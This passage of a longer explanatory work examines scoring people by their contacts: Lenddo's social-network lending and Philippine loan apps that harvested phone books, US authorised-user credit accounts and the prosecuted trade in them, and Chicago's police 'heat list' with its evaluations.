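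It isn't clear whether both scores ranked the same borrowers. The local credit score was also easy to beat in some places. One senior banker told Stewart that, as far as the bank could tell, the local score was a random number. Lenddo's score also combined data about friends with browsing habits, emails and phone use. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found that a person's own calling habits accounted for nearly all the gain from phone data, and Lenddo's gain may likewise have come almost entirely from borrowers' own behaviour.

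### The end of lending and Facebook's part in it

Lenddo stopped lending in January 2015. It sold its loan business to BanKO, a Philippine mobile savings bank whose parent group had invested in Lenddo, and began selling its score to banks and other companies. A bank that bought the score got evidence from a borrower's friends, but those friends would press the borrower to repay only if they knew about the loan and lost something when it failed.

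Facebook's rules probably had little to do with this decision. Until April 2014, a Facebook app could collect a great deal of data about the friends of anyone who signed up. Facebook then began to restrict this, and Lorenzetti dates the limits that shut lenders out to May 2015, four months after Lenddo had stopped lending. Lenddo must have known the limits were coming, but they would make a score that relied on Facebook friends harder to sell, so they were a poor reason to start selling it. Stewart explained the decision by saying that lending had only ever been the fastest way to get the data, which fits his offer to the banks in 2010.

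In 2015 Lenddo said it was analysing about 113 million relationships between more than 120 million profiles, but by 2017 it had processed only about 5 million credit applications. Each relationship links two profiles, so the average profile had fewer than two relationships, and Lenddo must have known most of these people only as friends of somebody else, not as applicants. Privacy International asked the company what it had collected about them and whether it still had the data, but had received no reply by the time it published.

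Lenddo's software for lenders' apps could also collect an applicant's phone contacts, text messages and call history. No public document shows that Lenddo turned to phones because of Facebook, but this data let it keep seeing whom an applicant knew.

Facebook's ban on using its data for eligibility decisions had a clearer effect on the British insurer Admiral, which planned to read customers' posts to help price their car insurance. Facebook refused it access just before the trial was due to start, according to ICAEW's *Social media can now affect your credit score*. Lenddo still listed Facebook among its sources after 2017. One of Lenddo's products only verified people's identities, for example by looking at who wished them a happy birthday each year, and it is debatable whether that counts as deciding eligibility.

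In late 2017 Lenddo merged with the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, which scored applicants by their answers to a psychological quiz. The merged company, LenddoEFL, ran into financial trouble around 2020. Its website was online in April 2026, and LenddoEFL's *Our Story* describes the company as a market leader, but that is weak evidence that it is still trading.

### Loan apps and phone books in the Philippines

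Lenddo's borrowers at least chose the people in their trusted networks, but many of the loan apps that spread through Asia and Africa in the following years copied every contact in the borrower's phone.

*Loan Apps* (Jacob, 2021), a Philippine report, begins with a doctor in Quezon City who got a call from a debt collector about her former assistant. The doctor was annoyed because she thought the assistant had named her as a reference without asking. More likely, the assistant had given a loan app access to her own phone, and the lender had found the doctor's number there. The doctor had never dealt with the lender, and the call told her about a debt that was none of her business.

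Jacob cites estimates that 52 million Filipinos, nearly 80 per cent of adults, could not get a bank loan, and that 124 online lenders were operating in 2019. In October 2020 nine of the top 20 finance apps in Google's Play Store were loan apps. Some charged up to 2.5 per cent a day, according to the Philippine Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates lenders. At that rate, a month's simple interest on $450 would be about $340, compared with about $11 at Lenddo's highest rate.

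Most complaints concerned debt collection. Collectors threatened borrowers, insulted them and told their relatives, friends and colleagues about the debt. Some lenders posted borrowers' photos on Facebook. By May 2019 the National Privacy Commission had received 485 complaints of harassment by collectors. The total reached 921 by September 2019 and 1,867 by December 2020.

Between September 2019 and April 2020, the SEC issued orders against 58 companies for lending without permits. It also banned unfair collection practices in a 2019 circular, and in November 2020 it revoked the permit of Super Cash Lending, a registered company that ran three apps, for breaking that ban. The Privacy Commission summoned 67 app operators and in October 2019 ordered the takedown of 26 apps whose owners had failed to appear.

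The Privacy Commission later credited its order with reducing complaints. New complaints did fall, from about 110 a month between May and September 2019 to about 63 a month from then until the end of 2020. But Jacob points out that the commission offered no proof that the order was responsible, and the pandemic had meanwhile halted the growth of the loan industry. By early 2021 the commission's website listed only two decisions on loan apps, and neither favoured the borrower or her contacts.

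These apps used phone books for more than debt collection. Lenders told applicants that contacts helped them judge who would repay, and some lenders counted the contacts and other loan apps on a phone as part of the assessment. According to ICAEW, the lending apps Tala and Branch considered whether people had saved their acquaintances under both first name and surname. This treats the phone book as a sign of the applicant's own habits, so it is not a network-based score in the sense used so far. The result would be the same if every contact were a defaulter.

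A lender could still use the same copy of the phone book for both purposes, and a borrower asked for access could not tell which one the lender intended. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) found that many apps' privacy policies describe collecting contacts, messages and call records as "creditworthiness assessment", even where the law forbids collecting them.

The practice also occurred outside the Philippines. *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* (2024) found that 44 per cent of reviews from Indonesia that complained of data theft or asked for data to be deleted concerned loan apps. Each other type of app accounted for less than 1 per cent. One reviewer had never received the loan, but the lender was still threatening to call everyone in the phone book. In a small study in Kenya, borrowers reported that apps were calling people who had never applied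 for a loan.

### The rules on contacts in 2026

Google's rule covers the most people, because more than 80 per cent of phones in Asia and Africa run its Android system. According to PhoneArena's *Google restricts loan shark apps from preying on you or your contacts*, Google has barred personal loan apps in its Play Store from reading contacts or photos since 31 May 2023. The version in force in June 2026, Google's *Financial Services*, also covers apps that offer lines of credit, find lenders for people or calculate loan costs. It forbids eight permissions, which cover contacts, photos, videos, stored files, phone numbers, precise location and the list of other apps on the phone.

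Google also makes lenders prove that they comply with national licensing rules. In India, an app must be on the Reserve Bank's list of approved digital lending apps. Google's *Policy Deadlines* applied this to new apps from 30 October 2025 and gave existing ones until 28 January 2026. Kenyan lenders need a central bank licence and an entry in the bank's public directory. Nigerian lenders need an approval letter from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, under a framework it first issued in 2022. Philippine lenders need an SEC registration and a certificate of authority, and must show both in the app's description.

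The four countries also restrict what lenders may do with phone data:

| Country | Limit on phone contacts | What triggers a breach |
|---|---|---|
| India | No access to contact lists, call logs or media files, even if the borrower agrees | Access |
| Nigeria | Outright bans on some kinds of phone data | Access |
| Philippines | Outright bans on some kinds of phone data; under the 2019 circular, collectors may not contact people in the phone book unless they are guarantors or co-borrowers | Access and harassment |
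| Kenya | Under the 2022 regulations, lenders may not use the phone book to message people about a late payment | Harassment |

Many lenders ignore these rules. Akanji and colleagues examined 434 loan apps from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines. Of the 342 or so that regulators had approved, 141 asked for phone permissions that national rules forbid, and 147 asked for permissions that Google forbids. An app may not use every permission it asks for, but when the researchers ran the apps, 37 of them sent sensitive data from the phone as soon as they opened, before the user had registered. After the researchers reported the apps, Google removed 93 of them, which together had more than 300 million installs.

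### Whether the rules reach scoring

Regulators wrote most of these rules to prevent harassment. The Kenyan rule on phone books covers messages to a late payer's contacts. A lender that used the phone book only to calculate a score, and never contacted anyone in it, would not break that rule, though it might break data-protection law. The Philippine circular works the same way.

Google and India ban loan apps from accessing phone contacts for any purpose, which also stops lenders from using contacts for scoring. This seems to be a side effect, since Akanji and colleagues describe the purpose of Google's bans as protecting users from harassment and cyber-bullying. The company credolab, which sells scores built from phone data, warns lenders in its *Google Play Personal Loans Policy* that Google may reject or remove their apps, and offers them ways to adapt.

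Facebook's rule is the only one here that targets scoring directly. An app may read certain data but may not use it to decide who gets credit, and European law now takes the same approach to social network data. ConductAtlas' *Meta Platform Policy* warns that the rule may apply even to developers who use the data as a minor input to a score. The rule is hard to enforce because Facebook can see what data an app takes but not what the lender does with it. A ban on access is easier to enforce because a researcher can check an app's permissions without the lender's help.

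Bans on access to phone contacts also stop legitimate uses. Some lenders looked at whether applicants saved contacts under full names, which did not require judging or bothering anyone's friends, but they lost the data along with the debt collectors who shamed people. If that habit did predict repayment, some honest applicants with little credit history have lost a way to qualify. The published evidence is too weak to say how many.

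The bans on access also leave ways to score people by their contacts. Google's list of eight banned permissions omits call logs, which were enough to build the network in the phone-call study, although a separate Google policy limits their use and India forbids lenders to read them. Phone companies hold the same records without needing an app. Google's list also doesn't stop an app from asking a borrower to type in the names of three friends, as Lenddo did, and lowering the friends' scores if she fails to pay.

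## Authorised-user accounts: borrowing another person's credit history

In the United States, a close relationship can change a person's mainstream credit score even without phone or social-network data. A credit-card holder can add someone, often a spouse or child, to the account as an *authorised user*, who may spend on the card but has no legal duty to repay. Card issuers generally report the account to the credit bureaus for both people, and its whole history appears in the authorised user's file, including the years before they joined.

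Suppose a mother adds her 19-year-old son to a card that she has paid on time for 21 years. His credit file now shows all 21 years of on-time payments. A score that counts this account is partly network-based, but unlike the rule in Facebook's patent, it uses only the shared account from the mother's credit history. Her other debts stay out of his file, and his debts stay out of hers.

### A rule written for married women

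Authorised-user accounts count in credit scores largely because of a 1975 rule. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes its history. Married women had complained to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that they could not get credit because lenders reported couples' joint accounts in the husband's name alone. The Federal Reserve responded with a rule in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. If an authorised user is the cardholder's spouse, the lender must report the account for both of them. A lender assessing either spouse must also consider the history of the couple's shared accounts, when available.

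The Federal Reserve gave two other reasons. Some states made one spouse liable for the other's debts, and the user had often done as much as the holder to build an account's good record.

The rule covers only spouses, but most card issuers reported every authorised user without telling the bureaus which ones were spouses. Scoring models therefore had to count all authorised users' shared accounts to be sure of including those of spouses. FICO scores traditionally gave these accounts the same weight as a person's own.

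### The sale of places on good accounts

By 2007, companies were selling authorised-user places on strangers' credit cards. The industry calls this "piggybacking" or renting a *tradeline*, meaning an account on a credit report. According to Avery and colleagues, a buyer paid between $1,000 and $2,000, and a cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer got neither a card nor the account number. Brokers looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with credit limits above $50,000.

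The tie was easy to fake because the cardholder gave up so little. The buyer's debts never entered the cardholder's file, so the cardholder's score was safe, whereas selling a friendship in the model of Wei and colleagues would lower the seller's own score. The cardholder also risked little money, unlike friends who bid on each other's loans on Prosper. The main danger was that the buyer might persuade the issuer to send a card, which would give the buyer a legal right to spend on the account.

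An account may also stay on the buyer's report indefinitely, even after the cardholder has removed the buyer, according to *Systems and methods for minimizing effects of authorized user credit tradelines* (Becker, 2013), a patent owned by the credit bureau TransUnion.

### What a good account adds to a score

Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve studied a random national sample of TransUnion records from June 2003, before the trade in authorised-user accounts had spread. They could score 232,467 people, all of whom had at least one account of their own. They built their own scoring model because they had no access to the commercial ones. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and one point equals roughly five FICO points, the conversion used for the figures below.

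Thirty-five per cent of these people were authorised users of at least one account. The share was 54 per cent among married women, 43 per cent among married men, 40 per cent among white people and 20 per cent among black people.

The researchers first recalculated each authorised user's score without the shared accounts. The accounts had added only about 2 points on average, and the median effect was zero. They then added an ideal account to everybody's record, opened in March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. The last column of the table shows how many people with *subprime* scores, the lowest band, would have moved into a higher band.

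| Group | Average effect of the shared accounts people already had | Average gain from adding the ideal account | Subprime borrowers who would move up a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +2 | +35 | 28% |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | +24 | +97 | 50% |
| Oldest account of their own under two years old | +25 | +112 | 43% |
| More than ten accounts of their own | −1 | +17 | 19% |
| Two or more late payments in the past two years | 0 | +29 | 8% |

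Existing shared accounts had so little effect partly because they resembled the user's own. People with two or more recent late payments had a delinquency rate of 10.7 per cent on the accounts where they were authorised users, compared with 0.4 per cent for people with none. Homophily, shared household money or the user's own spending could each explain this. Accounts shared through a real relationship usually matched the user's own credit record, but people who bought authorised-user status could choose accounts that didn't.

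The ideal account was close to the best a buyer could hope for, and Avery and colleagues treat the gains as an upper limit. It helped people with short histories far more than people with bad ones, although most sellers offered to fix bad credit. Adding the account noticeably lowered the scores of about 7 per cent of people with two or fewer accounts. The model used a separate formula for people with few accounts, and the extra account moved some of them to a formula that penalised their past problems more heavily.

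### FICO's plan to ignore the accounts

On 5 June 2007 Fair Isaac, now called FICO, announced that the next version of its score, FICO 08, would leave out authorised-user accounts. The company said it wanted to protect lenders from services that sold card histories. Major lenders had asked for the change, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on Piggybacking Creates Unintentional Woes*.

Mortgage lenders were especially worried. In November 2007 the rating agency Fitch pointed to authorised-user accounts in the files of borrowers who had defaulted despite high FICO scores. The presence of these accounts was weak evidence that the borrowers had bought them, since about a third of Americans with a score had an authorised-user account.

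Leaving the accounts out would have stopped people from gaming the score in this way. VantageScore, a rival score that the three big credit bureaus introduced in 2006, had never counted them. But several banks told Fair Isaac that they relied on the FICO score to meet their duty to consider spouses' shared accounts and, according to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, that they would not use a version that forced them to meet that duty some other way.

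Thomas Quinn, a Fair Isaac vice president, told a congressional hearing on 29 July 2008 that FICO 08 would count authorised-user accounts after all, and that the company had consulted the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (House Committee on Financial Services, *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores*, 2008). In a press release two days later, Fair Isaac (2008) estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users.

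VantageScore's chief executive, Barrett Burns, disputed the legal argument, telling American Banker that lenders complied with the law just as well when they used a score without these accounts. The regulation governs what lenders consider, and a lender can look at a spouse's account separately from the score. Fair Isaac had a commercial reason to reverse its decision, whether or not the law required it.

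### What spouses would have lost

Avery and colleagues also tested the effect of removing these accounts and refitting the scoring model. The scores of people who had such accounts fell by only 1.5 points on average. Married women lost 1.4 points, compared with 0.2 for married men.

Some scores changed by more than these averages. About 10 per cent of the married women who were authorised users lost more than 37 points, while 7.5 per cent gained that much. Authorised users with two or fewer accounts of their own lost 26 points on average.

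The study also had to leave out people who had no accounts except as authorised users, such as a wife whose cards are all in her husband's name. If a score ignores those accounts, she may have nothing in her file to score, which is the problem the 1975 rule was meant to solve.

Being added to a relative's card is still a common way to start a credit history. *Presumption of Creditworthiness*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that more than 32 million American adults have no credit score and describes such help from relatives as a privilege that many of them lack.

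Removing the accounts would also have made predictions slightly worse. The researchers tested how well each version of the score predicted repayment on new accounts that people opened in their own names. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the percentages of bad and good payers who score below the cut-off. A higher KS means the score separates the two groups better.

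| Group | KS with shared accounts | KS without them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Two or fewer accounts of their own | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| Three to five accounts of their own | 51.6 | 53.6 |
| Married women | 63.5 | 62.1 |
| Single women | 55.8 | 56.6 |

Authorised-user accounts barely improved predictions overall but helped most where people's own records were thinnest, as in the study of borrowers' family ties in Latin America. However, for people with three to five accounts, which is still a short record, the score was more accurate without the authorised-user accounts. Including them improved predictions for married women and made them slightly worse for single women, as one would expect if a shared account is informative mainly when the two people also share their money. The data come from 2003, so they show the value of mostly genuine ties, and purchased ties would make the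 accounts less informative.

### Telling relatives from customers

Fair Isaac did not publish its method for protecting FICO 08. It said in a press release that the new formula would reduce the effect of tampering while letting spouses and other genuine users benefit. But Quinn told American Banker that there was no way to know whether an authorised user was a relative or a stranger, so some abuse would remain possible. Under older versions, being added to a good account could raise a score by as much as 400 points. The new version would add much less, but genuine users would also lose part of the benefit.

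According to this explanation, FICO 08 mainly reduced the value of buying a place on someone else's card. This can deter cheats without the score having to identify them, but it also takes points from honest users. The change took effect slowly because each lender decided when to switch to the new version, which could take years.

Other companies tried to detect purchased ties. Becker's patent, which TransUnion applied for in October 2008, compares the accounts where a person is an authorised user with the accounts they are responsible for. The software adds up a feature such as age or credit limit for each group, divides the first total by the second, and alerts the lender if the result is too high. Suppose a man whose only card is two years old buys a place on a 20-year-old account. His ratio for age is 10, the same as that of a woman who has used her husband's card for 20 years and got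 her own two years ago. The alert may be a good reason to ask her a question, but a lender that refused everyone it flagged would turn away people the 1975 rule protects.

Cogent Road, a software company in San Diego, introduced a similar tool in July 2008. American Banker's *Software Finds Borrowers Using Credit Lifting Ploy* reported that, in early use, the tool found that improper authorised-user arrangements had raised the scores of two in every 100 borrowers by at least 10 per cent. The company was selling the tool, which estimated the probability of manipulation but did not prove that anyone had paid. Avery and colleagues thought it was difficult, if not impossible, to identify purchased accounts from credit-bureau data.

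Card issuers were better placed to help, because they could have asked how each new user was related to the cardholder and told the bureaus. William DiPaolo, managing partner of Cogent Road, instead proposed that bureaus keep a separate account for each authorised user, based on that person's own payments. Buying a place on someone's account would then be worthless, since the buyer never uses the card. The bureaus would also record a spouse's own payments, but parents could no longer pass on years of good history to their children.

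### Action against the sellers

On 16 October 2008, the FTC sued RCA Credit Services of Florida, one of the companies selling authorised-user places. RCA charged from $500 to more than $3,000 and promised to lift customers' scores into the 700s in as little as 30 days. Avery and colleagues were mistaken when they wrote in March 2010 that the FTC had not yet acted against such companies.

The evidence in *Federal Trade Commission v. RCA Credit Services, LLC* (2010), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, shows that many buyers got little. For several customers, the accounts never appeared on their credit reports. One man was promised an account with a $25,000 limit and got one with a $3,800 limit, which raised his score by two or three points at most. RCA's records showed only three customers with scores above 700.

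The court ruled against RCA on most of the case in July 2010. After a trial, it also ruled against RCA on the remaining count, about the promised scores. FICO's simulations supported the FTC on that count. Duque-Ribeiro, in *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization*, reported that adding established accounts with clean records rarely lifted low scores into the 700s quickly. The court issued an amended final judgment in October 2010.

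In March 2020 the FTC brought and settled a similar case against BoostMyScore, a Colorado company that charged between $325 and $4,000. According to the FTC, it advertised gains of 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks. In the Federal Reserve simulation, only people with very little credit history gained that much on average, and only from an ideal account. The judgment was for $6,630,678, but the company and its owner, William Airy, had to pay only $64,863 because they could not afford more.

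BoostMyScore also coached cardholders to deceive their banks. The FTC quoted its advice to hang up if bank staff became too curious about a new user, before they could transfer the call. Card issuers were evidently trying to close such accounts, and the sellers saw this as a serious threat.

The settlement bars BoostMyScore from selling any service that adds someone as an authorised user without actual access to the account. This makes the tie harder to fake, because a cardholder who gives a stranger a working card may have to pay for whatever the stranger buys, and few people would take that risk for $200 a month. Most parents and spouses already accept it. But the condition binds only the defendants, not other sellers, card issuers or score makers.

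Whether the trade itself is illegal is less clear. Becker's patent called it legal but deceptive. BoostMyScore also told customers it was legal, but according to the law firm Orrick (2020), the FTC replied that it had never reached that conclusion and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not protect the practice. The cases have mostly concerned how companies sold the service, including false promises and advance fees, which federal law forbids for credit repair. State AG Report's *FTC Settles with Operators of Alleged Credit Repair Scheme* describes another case, in which piggybacking was one of several services behind an $18.9 million judgment.

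The trade was still going in 2025. On 4 December, Colorado settled with Personal Tradelines, a Denver company whose customers had to promise not to use the credit or contact the cardholder. It advertised that a good account raised scores by 15 to 45 points on average, far less than RCA or BoostMyScore claimed and close to the 35 points in the simulation. The Colorado Attorney General's *Stipulation and Final Agency Order* (2025) found that the company had charged in advance, failed to give customers the required disclosures and not fully described its services. The company agreed to pay $20,000 and stop serving people in Colorado, but the order does not stop it from selling places on strangers' cards in other states.

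## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

The Chicago police estimated who was in danger from gun violence using ties that they had created themselves by arresting people together. Between 2012 and 2019 the department scored people's risk of involvement in gun violence with six successive models built by researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT). The first five produced the Strategic Subjects List, also known as the "heat list". The first version scored people entirely on their contacts.

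### Shootings among people arrested together

The idea came from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who uses arrest records to draw networks linking people arrested for the same incident. In *Tragic, but not random*, Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto (2015) found that 70 per cent of the victims of nonfatal shootings in Chicago over six years were in co-arrest networks that held less than 6 per cent of the city's population. The yearly rate of fatal and nonfatal shootings combined was 740.5 per 100,000 people inside a co-arrest network, compared with 62.1 for the whole city, according to a Chicago magazine article reposted by PACEs Connection.

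Some of that gap exists because the networks contain only people with an arrest record, who probably face more danger than other residents whoever their friends are. But Papachristos and colleagues also found that a person's odds of getting shot rose with their exposure to gunshot victims in the network.

Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017), in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*, treated shootings like an infection. In a network of 138,163 people, they attributed 63.1 per cent of 11,123 shootings to contagion from another person, who had typically been shot about four months earlier. The police could not have used this model to forecast shootings. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* that it used some co-arrests from after the date when the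 forecast would have been made, and that Green and colleagues tested it on the same data they had fitted it to.

### How the first version ranked people

Papachristos's earlier papers on homicide inspired the first version, which estimated a person's risk of being murdered from two numbers. The first was the number of people arrested with that person who later became homicide victims, called first-degree links. The second was the number of victims one step further away, called second-degree links. Suppose the police arrest Andre with Carl, and on another day arrest Andre with Dion. If someone then kills Carl, Andre has a first-degree link and Dion has a second-degree link, although Dion may never have met Carl.

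The model counted links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which each extra link added more risk than the one before. Curves like this are unreliable for people with the most links. If risk grew with the square of the number of links, and 4 links meant 80 times the average risk, then 20 links would mean 2,000 times. Hardly anyone has that many links, so the estimate would be hard to check. The real model produced risk estimates thousands of times the average, so the researchers capped the score at "500+".

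Like the lending rule in Facebook's patent, this version ignored the person's own record. But the people it picked had an average of 19 arrests, compared with 11 for everyone with at least one link to a homicide victim. Each arrest is another chance to be arrested with somebody, so counting links was partly an indirect way of counting arrests.

The department planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Staff then reviewed the names and changed some of them, so the 426 people on the list issued on 26 March 2013 were not exactly those with the highest scores. About 96 per cent were male and 77 per cent were African-American, and their average age at their last arrest was under 23.

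### What the RAND evaluation found

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Their figures for the following year give a good idea of the model's accuracy, although they did not set out to test it.

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
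| Linked to a homicide victim but not listed | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Arrested before, no link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | Almost 2 million | 85 | Under 0.01% |

People who had a link but were not on the list died at about 12 times the rate of other people with an arrest record. Yet the list contained only 3 of the 405 victims, and more than 99 per cent of the people on it survived the year. A list of everybody with a link would have had nearly 18,000 names and still left out five out of six victims.

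Saunders and colleagues tested whether the list prevented violence by comparing people on it with similar people who were not. The department would not choose names at random, but district quotas and staff discretion had kept some high scorers off the list. The researchers weighted the unlisted people to match the listed ones on age, race, arrests and links. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month when the list came out, but the researchers found similar drops when they repeated the analysis with release dates up to six months earlier, so the decline had started before the list existed.

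Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, based on nine arrests compared with five in the matched group. Police officials told the researchers that when a shooting occurred, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects, which could explain the difference. Saunders and colleagues thought the other explanation, that the list somehow provoked shootings, was unlikely.

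### Later versions and the person's own record

By version 3 the model had more variables, and co-arrests with people involved in shootings were only one of them. Version 5, in use by August 2016, dropped co-arrests. In a news release, *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), the Chicago Police Department said IIT had found that a person's own recent record was much more important. Version 5 used eight attributes, listed on the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page: age at latest arrest, times shot, times assaulted, arrests for violence, arrests for drugs, arrests for weapons, gang affiliation, and the recent trend in criminal activity.

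The department also said that version 5 was more than three times as accurate as version 1, which is plausible. Of the 426 people on the first list, 29 (6.8 per cent) were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. At that pace, the share would have been about 10 per cent over 18 months. IIT reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in version 4 were involved in gun violence over 18 months. But IIT built the model, and no outsider checked versions 2 to 5.

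Meanwhile the list had grown from 426 names to 399,412 by July 2018, as the police gave everyone arrested in the previous four years a score from 0 to 500. A police spokesman said that people came to the department's attention at scores of 250 and above. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, found that 287,404 people, or 72 per cent of those in the data the city released, scored above 250. Age alone explained about 89 per cent of the variation in scores.

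Monica Davey of the New York Times reported in 2016 that, according to the police, more than 70 per cent of people shot that year were on the list. That is little evidence that the scores were accurate, because hundreds of thousands of people had one. The police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the violence. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) reported that the 1,400 people with the highest scores accounted for less than 20 per cent of the city's gun violence in 2016. Even that figure may overstate how well the score predicted violence. Being shot raised a person's score, and the released scores used data up to July 2016, so some people may have scored highly because they had already been shot that year.

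The sixth and last version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, used contacts again and replaced scores with five risk tiers in January 2019. Hollywood, in *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, says that it adjusted people's risks so that those with many co-arrest links to each other ended up with similar risks. Haro Alonso explains in *Individual-Based Risk Models for Crime Prevention and Medical Prognosis*, the 2018 IIT thesis that developed it, that the method, a *conditional random field*, suits cases where one person's risk depends partly on other people's.

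Suppose that, based on their own records, one man has an estimated risk of 30 per cent and a friend arrested with him several times has a risk of 4 per cent. The model might adjust these to 27 and 8 per cent, which would move the friend from the "low" tier to "moderate". The Chicago Police Department's web page on the model lists six attributes, all from the person's own record, and leaves out this adjustment.

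### How much contacts add to a person's own record

Heller and colleagues tested this with the same police records. Their model used 1,411 facts about each person to predict who would get shot in the next 18 months. They checked it on a later period than the one they fitted it to. Of the 500 people it ranked highest, 16.6 per cent were shot, compared with 0.2 per cent of all Chicagoans. They also rebuilt the model without some of the data and counted how many gunshot victims were still among the 4,244 people it ranked highest.

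| Data in the model | Gunshot victims identified |
|---|---|
| Everything | 486 |
| Without contacts' records | About the same |
| Without the person's own arrests | 432 |
| Without either | 383 |

Adding contacts' records let the model identify 49 more victims when it lacked the person's own arrests, but almost no more when it had them. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in phone data. The Chicago police dropped contacts from version 5 for a similar reason. Restoring them in version 6 is harder to justify, since no published test shows that they improved it.

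### Help or enforcement

The department argued that the list directed help to people in danger. Its 2016 release describes "Custom Notifications", in which police officers, community members and social-service workers visited a person at high risk and his close family or friends. They told him that he might be killed or spend his life in prison, that his community wanted to support him, and where he could get help. Miles Wernick, who led the IIT team, told Chicago magazine that nobody should ever use the scores to arrest or harass people.

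Little of this happened during the 2013 pilot. Commanders got no specific instructions, and most told their officers to visit listed people at home or approach them when they saw them. Only one of the 22 districts sent a commander and someone from a non-profit to offer services. The list did not come up in more than two-thirds of the 48 presentations that RAND's researchers watched at police management meetings. Some of the advice from senior officers was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and look for ways to detain them for longer. Hollywood told Fortune (2016) that the programme "just got lost" among other initiatives until the police needed to find suspects.

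The visits were more common by 2016, when the police attempted 1,024 and completed 558, but only 26 people came to a meeting where officials offered services. Chicago magazine contrasted this with four gang raids in which the police arrested 280 people who had scores. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nearly anyone with a recent arrest had a score by then, and the police might have arrested the 280 even if they had not had scores.

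The Chicago Police Department's *Gang Violence Reduction Strategy* (2015), an order in force in January 2019, made membership of the list one of the criteria for a programme that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders. If the police arrested someone they had previously visited, the rules also called for the highest possible charges. The department nevertheless said on its web page that the final model "under no circumstance" entered into enforcement decisions.

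READI Chicago, a violence-prevention programme, used a model related to that of Heller and colleagues to identify men at very high risk. It gave their names to community organisations, which invited them to take part, but shared no information about them with the police. Outreach workers also chose men themselves. According to Heller and colleagues, the men outreach workers picked benefited more than those the algorithm picked, but only if the algorithm also rated them as high-risk.

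### The inspector general's findings and the end of the list

Chicago's Office of Inspector General reviewed the last two versions in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) and concluded that the scores were an unreliable basis for police work. The department did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect changes in people's lives during that time, and anyone first arrested in 2017 had no score.

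The models also treated every arrest as proof of an offence, even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted the person. A gunshot victim with no arrest record got no score, because the police had no identification number for him.

Few officers knew what a score meant. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or their associates; confirmed members made up 16.3 per cent. Any officer could look up the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. The county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, and scores also reached the mayor's office and the county prosecutor, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access.

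People with scores had much less access than these agencies. The police released the data in 2017 after a long legal battle with the Chicago Sun-Times, but without names, so nobody could look themselves up. A person might learn of a high score from a visit. Posadas could not find out how anyone could lower a score or get off the list, other than by growing older. The inspector general's recommendations covered data quality, training and official access, but did not include a way for people to see or dispute their own entries.

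The department said that it never used race, sex or neighbourhood. Chicago magazine calculated that 56 per cent of the city's black men aged 20 to 29 had a score. According to the inspector general, the racial make-up of those scored matched that of people arrested in Chicago. Gang affiliation was one of version 5's attributes, and Windy City Times reported that 75 per cent of the people labelled as gang-affiliated in the data were black and 21 per cent Latino.

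The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grants, which totalled $3.8 million, ran out. The department had made no plan to run the model without IIT and had never obtained a copy of the algorithm.

### How police attention feeds the score

Police who watch a man closely arrest him more often because they find offences they would otherwise have missed, whereas a bank doesn't make a borrower miss payments by watching her closely. Suppose Leon and Marcus carry guns equally often, and one search in ten finds a gun on either of them. Officers search Leon ten times a year and Marcus five times, so on average Leon has one weapons arrest a year and Marcus one every two years. A score that counts weapons arrests rates Leon as riskier. If officers respond by searching Leon twenty times a year, his arrests double and the gap widens, although neither man's behaviour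 has changed.

A score that uses contacts spreads this to the people around Leon. If the police search his car and arrest a friend along with him, the final model would move the friend's estimated risk closer to Leon's. The friend can't remove this link the way he could unfriend someone on Facebook, because it is a record of something the police did.

The evidence that Chicago's scores led to arrests that then raised the scores is incomplete. Saunders and colleagues found that listed people were about 50 per cent more likely than similar people to have a recorded street stop in the following year. Their arrests also rose by an estimated 22 per cent, but that could be chance. New arrests could not raise scores from 2016 to 2019, because the department did not update the scores in that period. But the final model used the previous four years of arrests, including any that the old scores had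 prompted.

Police attention could also make the list look more accurate than it was. Later versions counted a prediction as correct if the person was shot or was arrested for a shooting. If officers searched the list for suspects, their arrests would tend to confirm its predictions, whether or not they had the right person. In the early 2010s, Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and fewer than 10 per cent of nonfatal shootings, so who was arrested could depend heavily on whom they chose to investigate.

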